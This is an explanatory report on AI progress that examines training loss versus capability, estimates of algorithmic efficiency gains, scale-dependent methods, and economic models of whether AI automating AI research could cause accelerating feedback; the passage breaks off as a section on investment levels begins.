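Unusually large training runs probably don't explain Anthropic's gains. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and often far fewer. He didn't give a figure for each model, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's training compute grew from one generation to the next. OpenAI has disclosed even less about its runs.

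### Why capability scores show no matching break

Capability rose quickly in the years when loss fell slowly. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137.

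Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan concludes that large-scale RL greatly raised capability with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. He still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

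RL explains how capability could rise while loss stayed flat, but not why capability growth didn't speed up further when loss fell steeply in 2026. METR found no break at that date in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. Some effect would be expected, since a lower loss presumably reflects some aspects of intelligence.

METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an answer in a note on 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. They suggest that models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how well the finished model uses extra output tokens, for instance by reasoning for longer. Both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so improvement in either ability can raise a score. The balance between the two abilities has changed over time at OpenAI.

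An index that rises by a steady 14 points a year could hide a sharp bend in the loss curve. For example, better use of tokens might add 12 points in 2025 and a better base model 2. In 2026, better use of tokens might add 4 points and a better base model 10.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis. According to 机器之心, Kaplan cites an OpenAI finding that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and the benefit of a better base model should be easiest to see in those tasks. But the hypothesis also requires gains from the use of tokens to have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. This is less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from work on token use to pretraining, or if the easy gains from RL were running out.

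The break could also exist but be too small to detect. OpenAI's ECI scores rose faster after April 2026, but the difference is within their margin of error, so a moderate acceleration is still consistent with the indices.

METR could test its hypothesis by running old and new models with the same low limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have started to climb faster in early 2026. It would also mean that a company planning its spending can't convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of capability at a fixed rate, because the rate depends on how much the company is investing in RL and reasoning at the time.

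### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful chart missing from OpenAI's record is one of loss against training compute, which Raschka asked for the day the record was published. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, larger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods have improved, and the size of the gap measures the improvement.

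Even this chart wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods. OpenAI would also have to say when its researchers first tested each major improvement and when it first went into a released model. A long list of ideas from 2024 and 2025 that all reached products in 2026 would support gw. Ideas that AI systems proposed and the company adopted within weeks would point to research feedback. The losses of the large runs that reportedly failed would show how far OpenAI's pretraining had fallen behind.

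OpenAI could settle most of the doubts about measurement by reporting its loss per character of text, which removes the effect of the tokenizer, and by repeating the test on several kinds of text besides its own code. Results from a series of models trained at different sizes with one recipe would also let researchers estimate the floor and work out whether, without better methods, the next fall in loss, from 0.76 to 0.69, would take 4 times the compute or 46 times.

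## How much progress comes from better algorithms instead of more compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures showing how much of the 2026 fall in loss came from better methods. For earlier years, some researchers have estimated algorithmic efficiency by comparing many released models and inferring how much less compute the newer ones needed, while others have retrained small models with and without particular innovations. The results differ widely, largely because some important methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

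### Comparing released models

The simplest comparison picks a level of performance and tracks how much compute new models need to reach it. Few models fall at any one level, so the trend depends on a handful of points. A statistical fit can use all the models at once. In simplified form, it assumes that

L = E + (C₀ / (C × 2^(t/h)))^α

Effective compute is C × 2^(t/h), where C is physical compute, t is the release date in years, and h is the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given loss to halve. Researchers choose the h that best fits the data, so "algorithmic progress" is whatever improvement physical compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for extra inputs.

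The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year (range 1.8 to 6.3).

The method has difficulty separating algorithms from compute because compute has grown over time. If every developer had increased compute by the same factor each year, any division of the credit between the two would fit equally well. The estimate therefore relies on models released at the same time with different amounts of compute, and it assumes that their developers had equally good methods. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February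 2026). Ho cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the study's 95% interval also widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

Ho's best guess for the current rate is nevertheless higher, about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes training after pretraining, which the 2024 figure left out. But Ho also points out that a tenfold rate looks strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs.

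Better data may explain part of this. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates the saving.

### Removing innovations and retraining

An ablation experiment avoids confusing the effect of compute with the effect of date. Researchers remove one component from a modern training recipe, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments on small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

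The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network called an LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's experiments showed the same overlap. Their separate gains from newer data and newer model recipes multiply to 44-fold over six years, but the jointly measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total.

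A public competition gives a similar rate. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post from the same project as the ablation study, estimates that efficiency at this size improves about 1.6-fold a year. Some of the tricks entrants use may work only on small models, but others have proved useful more widely. METR (2026) notes that the Muon optimiser, a rule for adjusting parameters that featured in the competition, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

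### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Small experiments could miss most of the progress from better algorithms if the best methods work better at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. The design might improve results as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

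Suppose a company adopts the new design for small runs and then scales up without inventing anything else. Its measured advantage over the old design rises from 1.1 to 4. An analyst comparing the models would record this rise as algorithmic progress, although it came entirely from buying more compute.

Gundlach's team found a real case in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Reducible loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The two reach equal loss when

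A_L × C_L^(−0.067) = A_T × C_T^(−0.093)

where L stands for LSTM, T for Transformer, and each A is a constant. Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

C_L / C_T = constant × C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C_T^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at one loss level to 29-fold at a lower one.

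The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its compute figure for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and moving from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates to more than 10,000 times the compute of the largest models in the experiments, which had only 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The main conclusion is more robust, since the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests.

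The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. If a company keeps training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant if the mixture-of-experts design always doubles efficiency, as Gundlach's team assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later experiments suggesting that the advantage over ordinary Transformers also grows with compute.

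Forethought also estimates how much algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Using an earlier version of the ablation study, it finds a 155-fold gain, compared with 21,400-fold with growing compute. Forethought spreads these gains over 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 13 months at fixed compute and 7 months with growing compute. The LessWrong post spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling time of 18 months at fixed compute.

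The share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on which estimate is used. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, small fixed-size models | 1.6 times | 8 times | 23% |
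| 2024 study of released models | 2.7 times | 13.5 times | 38% |
| Ho's 2026 best guess | 10 times | 50 times | 59% |

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes even less of the progress at the frontier to algorithms. It finds that compute there rose almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, about a fifth of the combined growth on a log scale. But it also finds that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same capability, so private methods may matter a great deal.

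Scale-dependence can't explain all of this progress. Ho observes that capabilities kept improving in the year before February 2026 though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a likelier cause. The benefit of better data can also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

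### Whether frequent measurement solves the problem

The distortion matters most to people forecasting research feedback, because they often ask what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson accepts that scale-dependence makes past efficiency gains look too large for this purpose, but argues that the error is small if companies compare each new model with a recent one, which he guesses they do.

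In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company calculates an efficiency gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

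Frequent comparisons reduce the distortion because both models already use most of the same methods. If neither model is an LSTM, for example, the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't affect the calculation. Only methods adopted since the last measurement can distort the result. If the saving from such a method grows with compute C as C^s, and compute grows by a factor of k between measurements, the company overstates the saving by a factor of k^s. Davidson's numbers for mixture of experts imply s = 0.11, compared with 0.39 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

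| Time between measurements | Growth in compute at fivefold a year | Overstatement, mixture-of-experts example | Overstatement, LSTM to Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| 1 year | 5 times | 1.20 times | 1.87 times |
| 3 years | 125 times | 1.72 times | 6.5 times |

Davidson's reply therefore works well for quarterly measurements and less well for annual ones. Companies may not get a clean full-scale comparison every quarter. OpenAI's record contains 13 models in about four years, but several have almost identical losses, which suggests that new base models arrive less often than new products. Companies run smaller experiments more often, but these measure savings at a smaller scale.

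Even the error in Davidson's own example could change the forecast. Reducing the annual gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, and published estimates of the returns to AI research lie on both sides of the threshold for runaway research feedback.

A harder problem is that growing compute affects which methods researchers find. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use, seemed to offer little in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare. Its value became clear as models grew. Davidson's correction holds compute fixed when measuring a method, but the researchers who found that method could run steadily larger experiments. If compute stopped growing, discoveries might slow down even if researchers had measured every past gain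 perfectly. However, Forethought adds that a much larger stock of chips might already make many undiscovered methods usable.

Davidson asks companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale. Those results would test his guess about the size of the distortion, but they wouldn't show how many of the methods took larger experiments to discover.

### Why scaling needs repeated doublings

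Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, treats efficiency as a condition for moving further along the power law. The law counts the operations that a standard version of the model would need, which Lu calls "logical compute". A developer pays for energy, chips and time. The energy needed is

energy = logical compute / efficiency

With an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute, or 6.7 doublings. Each doubling has to come from a bigger budget or greater efficiency, which here includes better chips, less precise arithmetic, model designs that skip unnecessary work, and software that reduces the time chips sit idle.

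Lu asks what happens if the annual energy budget stays constant while efficiency doubles β times a year. The total logical compute accumulated after t years, relative to its starting value, is

C(t) / C(0) = 1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2)

With the same exponent of 0.15, the reducible loss would fall to 70% of its starting value after ten years without improvement in efficiency. It would fall to 51% if efficiency doubled every two years, and to 21% if efficiency doubled every eight months.

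"Requires" is too strong for the short run, because a company can spend more instead. Investment in AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that pace, bigger budgets alone would supply the 6.7 doublings in about five years. Lu's argument holds over longer periods, because another decade of such growth would multiply annual investment by more than 9,500, which no economy could afford.

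Lu's formula also assumes that the rate of doubling doesn't depend on the budget, but the ablation results suggest it does. If algorithms improve more slowly when training runs stop growing, a company that freezes its budget would lose some of the efficiency gains it was counting on to replace new chips.

### A substitute below the frontier and a reason to spend at it

Better algorithms have clearly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier when it was released, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. These figures cover only the final training runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* likewise finds that technical progress has its greatest effect below the frontier, where it reduces the compute needed to match existing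 capabilities.

Leading companies have mostly used the savings to train better models. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that efficiency gains usually lead companies "to spend more, not less, on training models". The industry's record is consistent with this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improved by two to six times a year, yet compute in the largest training runs kept growing. Competition and rising revenue could have increased spending anyway, so the trend doesn't prove that efficiency gains caused the increase. They might have contributed because some gains are larger at larger scales. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one most benefits the company with the most chips.

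Anthropic is a partial exception because it appears to have reached the frontier without using the largest training runs. 机器之心 reports that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a level the industry's largest runs had probably already passed. But this figure covers single training runs and excludes the compute used for research experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic needed fewer chips overall. The evidence so far suggests that better algorithms have let companies behind the frontier use less compute, while companies at the frontier have kept buying more.

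## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

Past gains in algorithmic efficiency required growing numbers of researchers and experiments. Economists have adapted a standard model of innovation to ask what would happen if AI systems did that research. In the model, each improvement arrives sooner than the last if the feedback from research exceeds an exact threshold. Whether AI is above that threshold depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how heavily research relies on chips as well as thinking.

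### The feedback condition

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research going into it. In the model,

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

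A team of fixed size would therefore make slower progress over time, with each doubling of efficiency taking 41% longer than the last. Efficiency has kept growing at a fairly steady rate because companies have kept adding researchers and chips. If research grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and

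growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that λ is 0.6.

| Doubling | Months if β = 0.5 | Months if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 5th | 9.1 | 20.9 |
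| 10th | 6.4 | 41.8 |
| All ten | 90 | 242 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and in the second, 15% more. A thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years in the first case and twenty years in the second. But the first two doublings take 23 months and 26 months respectively, a difference too small to detect in today's noisy efficiency estimates.

The process behind AI progress could change if AI takes over the research. While people do the research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the research effort grows. Once AI does it, the pace depends on A itself, so the old trend doesn't predict the new speed. The old trend still helps indicate whether progress will speed up or slow down, because it reveals the ratio λ/β.

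*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) restates the threshold condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one and fades if it is below one. Higher baseline productivity, the constant k in the formula above, speeds up research without changing this number, so AI could make research several times faster and still leave it below the threshold.

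### Estimates of the returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of the central estimates are above one, but the range for image recognition extends below one, and Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting people who had published papers.

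In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the 1.4 for language models. They doubled it because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. Each adjustment is a judgement, and the result could easily have been below one. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

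Their headline result depends mostly on an initial jump in the speed of software progress, and less on later acceleration than it seems to. They estimate a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of recent progress into one year, with no new chips. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, and their median guess is that software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. They credit software with half of recent gains, so eight years of software progress in one year counts as four years of overall progress. After the initial jump, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, at their median values.

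### When research runs short of chips

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, and the test needs chips. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the thinking done by people and AI systems, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily a company can replace K with L or L with K. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research input then can't exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K, however many AI researchers the company runs.

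The table shows what happens to research input when labour grows and experimental compute stays the same. Both start at 1, with equal weights.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 16.6 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, a million AI researchers achieve barely more than a hundred do. If σ is 0.9, research speed is still capped, but it could increase enormously before reaching the cap. Evidence that σ is a little below one would therefore rule out endless acceleration but not a large burst.

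Acceleration is harder even in the middle case, where σ is exactly one. Davidson and Houlden assume this case and give labour an exponent of 0.5, which lowers the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.5, the example that accelerated in the first table now slows down, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. An exponent of 0.3 is consistent with Cotra's rough estimate that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double the pace of progress, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

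Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute and labour substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They gathered 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, chip rental prices and compute. The more a company increases its compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, the better substitutes the two are.

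The first specification counts compute in plain operations and gives σ = 2.58, well above one. The second counts how many experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

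The two specifications give different answers because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If operations become half as expensive while the largest runs grow fivefold, an experiment at that scale costs two and a half times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Under the first specification, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as happens with substitutes, while under the second they kept buying something that had become more expensive, as happens when there is no alternative.

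Neither estimate is conclusive, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute and set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, because the error shifts only the constant in the regression. But both estimates are unreliable if the true ratio changed.

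The choice between the specifications matters because the condition for lasting acceleration depends on whether σ is above or below one. If σ is above one, λ still has to exceed β. If σ is below one, β has to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Progress by a fixed team of human researchers would then accelerate too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Whether better software can sustain the loop

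Researchers at Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, have made the fullest case that software feedback could be enough. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments, but they list ways around this. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before a run begins, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear.

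These arguments are strong for research that works at small scale, but weaker when a method must be tested near the frontier. Greater efficiency doesn't allow more full-scale experiments if the company uses it to make its best model stronger. Eth and Davidson concede that a company whose best model is many generations beyond GPT-3 might learn little from GPT-3-sized tests. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* accordingly estimates only about a 50% chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration.

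Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, calls the way AI now speeds up AI research "lossy self-improvement". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists him among those who think AI research agents have so far picked only low-hanging fruit. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback, while Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

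METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training code in the NanoGPT speedrun as it spent more on them. The agents found easy speedups cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

Speeding up only part of a process also limits the overall gain. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important piece of code for training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. That code must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. AI may cause a burst of growth by speeding up the parts of research it is good at, followed by a slowdown once the other parts take up nearly all the remaining time.

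Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the loop of AI speeding up AI research depends on rising compute. The finding that many past algorithms helped mainly at larger scales supports his view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replies that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. No leading company has tested this, because none has stopped buying chips.

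### How much AI speeds up research today

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

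Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true multiple in March was probably somewhat below four. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the same rise implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

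Claude's progress is clearest on tasks where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are mainly useful for comparing models with people.

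Models' judgement about what to try next is improving more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to propose the next step. A Claude judge preferred the proposals of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choices 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

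When researchers become more productive, progress speeds up by a smaller multiple. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, four times as many researchers would raise the pace of software progress 1.5 times, and researchers who think four times as fast would double it. The doubling is close to METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's recent acceleration, although that estimate covers overall progress and has a wide range. One cause of the shortfall has already appeared at Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck because staff can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

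In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for changes of slope in long public records of discoveries. Reports of security flaws had shot up. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and the file-transfer tool cURL had disclosed 36 by late June, compared with 9. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but METR found that change harder to measure.

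Progress in algorithms, which matters most for research feedback, showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, an image-recognition speed contest, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial optimisation package. AI systems had made five of the improvements to the NanoGPT record, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. METR found this puzzling because other researchers had shown in January that a simple model could beat the best known results on five optimisation problems at trivial cost.

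METR acknowledges that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and OpenAI's fall in loss during 2026 is consistent with that. Some of the public contests may also be close to their limits. The August finding is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the laboratories, but it is evidence against the idea that cheap AI labour automatically speeds up every search for better algorithms.

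### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines such evidence into a single test. It multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes with each additional ECI point, and the number of ECI points gained from better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of one. It also uses Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. For the product to reach one, each point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

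Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were new and their benefit was unclear. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

The test's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If the speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold is closer to correct, each point would have to add more than a third. The 9% is probably too high, because it treats researchers' time as the only input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost of research, as one estimate cited in the paper suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

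But an average over 16 points can hide a recent surge. Anthropic's code output per engineer was flat until 2025 and rose most steeply in 2026. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate for those points would be 17% before allowing for the cost of chips and about 6% after. The feedback is probably still below the threshold and probably getting stronger. METR reports that its two researchers who co-wrote the paper can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

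### Feedback that needs more chips and feedback that needs fewer

If research labour and compute are poor substitutes (low σ), chips become more valuable as AI improves. Suppose that AI has multiplied research labour a thousandfold while compute for experiments has stayed the same. Doubling that compute then doubles research input if σ is 0.5, but raises it by 41% if σ is 1 and by only 2.6% if σ is 2. If Whitfill and Wu's second specification is right, a company with excellent AI researchers would badly need chips to test their ideas.

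If research labor can easily substitute for compute, the use of chips changes more than the need for them falls, because AI researchers also run on chips. With σ at 2, doubling the number of AI researchers almost doubles research input. OpenAI's use of compute already suggests this shift. The share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, although from an unknown and probably tiny base. Anthropic expects that if AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

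*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so additional chips bring diminishing returns and doubling the speed takes four times as many. It also assumes that the same compute yields ten times as much research by the end of the takeoff as at the start, so each chip contributes more as the models improve. No data yet confirm these assumptions.

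AI that speeds up AI research can reduce the need for chips when it makes existing services cheaper without creating new ones. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 in work that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%, so the same traffic needs about 13% less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not at most of the work that customers pay for. A company in that position could serve its users with a shrinking share of its hardware, and would have spare chips unless lower prices brought in enough extra use.

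Broader AI capabilities bring in revenue, and companies spend some of that revenue on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one, in which AI speeds up AI research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere leads to runaway growth within six years. The two loops strengthen each other, so together they can produce runaway growth when neither would alone.

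AI could also improve chips or help to make them. Forethought puts the chance that better chip technology alone would sustain acceleration at about 65%, and that for AI-driven chip production at about 80%, both higher than for software. Better designs yield more operations from each chip but make installed chips obsolete sooner, while automated production increases the number of chips and the electricity needed to run them. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that software feedback takes about three months for each new frontier model, whereas new chip designs take many months to reach data centres and chip factories take years to build. A software-driven burst would therefore run mostly on chips that companies had already installed or ordered when it began.

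## How the shape of progress sets the best level of investment

Suppose a research breakthrough lets a company get the same results from a tenth of the compute. Whether it should then buy more chips, fewer chips or the same number depends on how much a better model would earn, which a curve of capability against compute can't show.

### Three responses to a tenfold gain in efficiency

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the physical compute a company buys, and p the price per unit. The company spends pC and earns V(AC), the value of its effective compute. It should keep buying until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs. The cases below use invented value functions for illustration. In each, the best level of spending starts at 10, and efficiency then rises tenfold.

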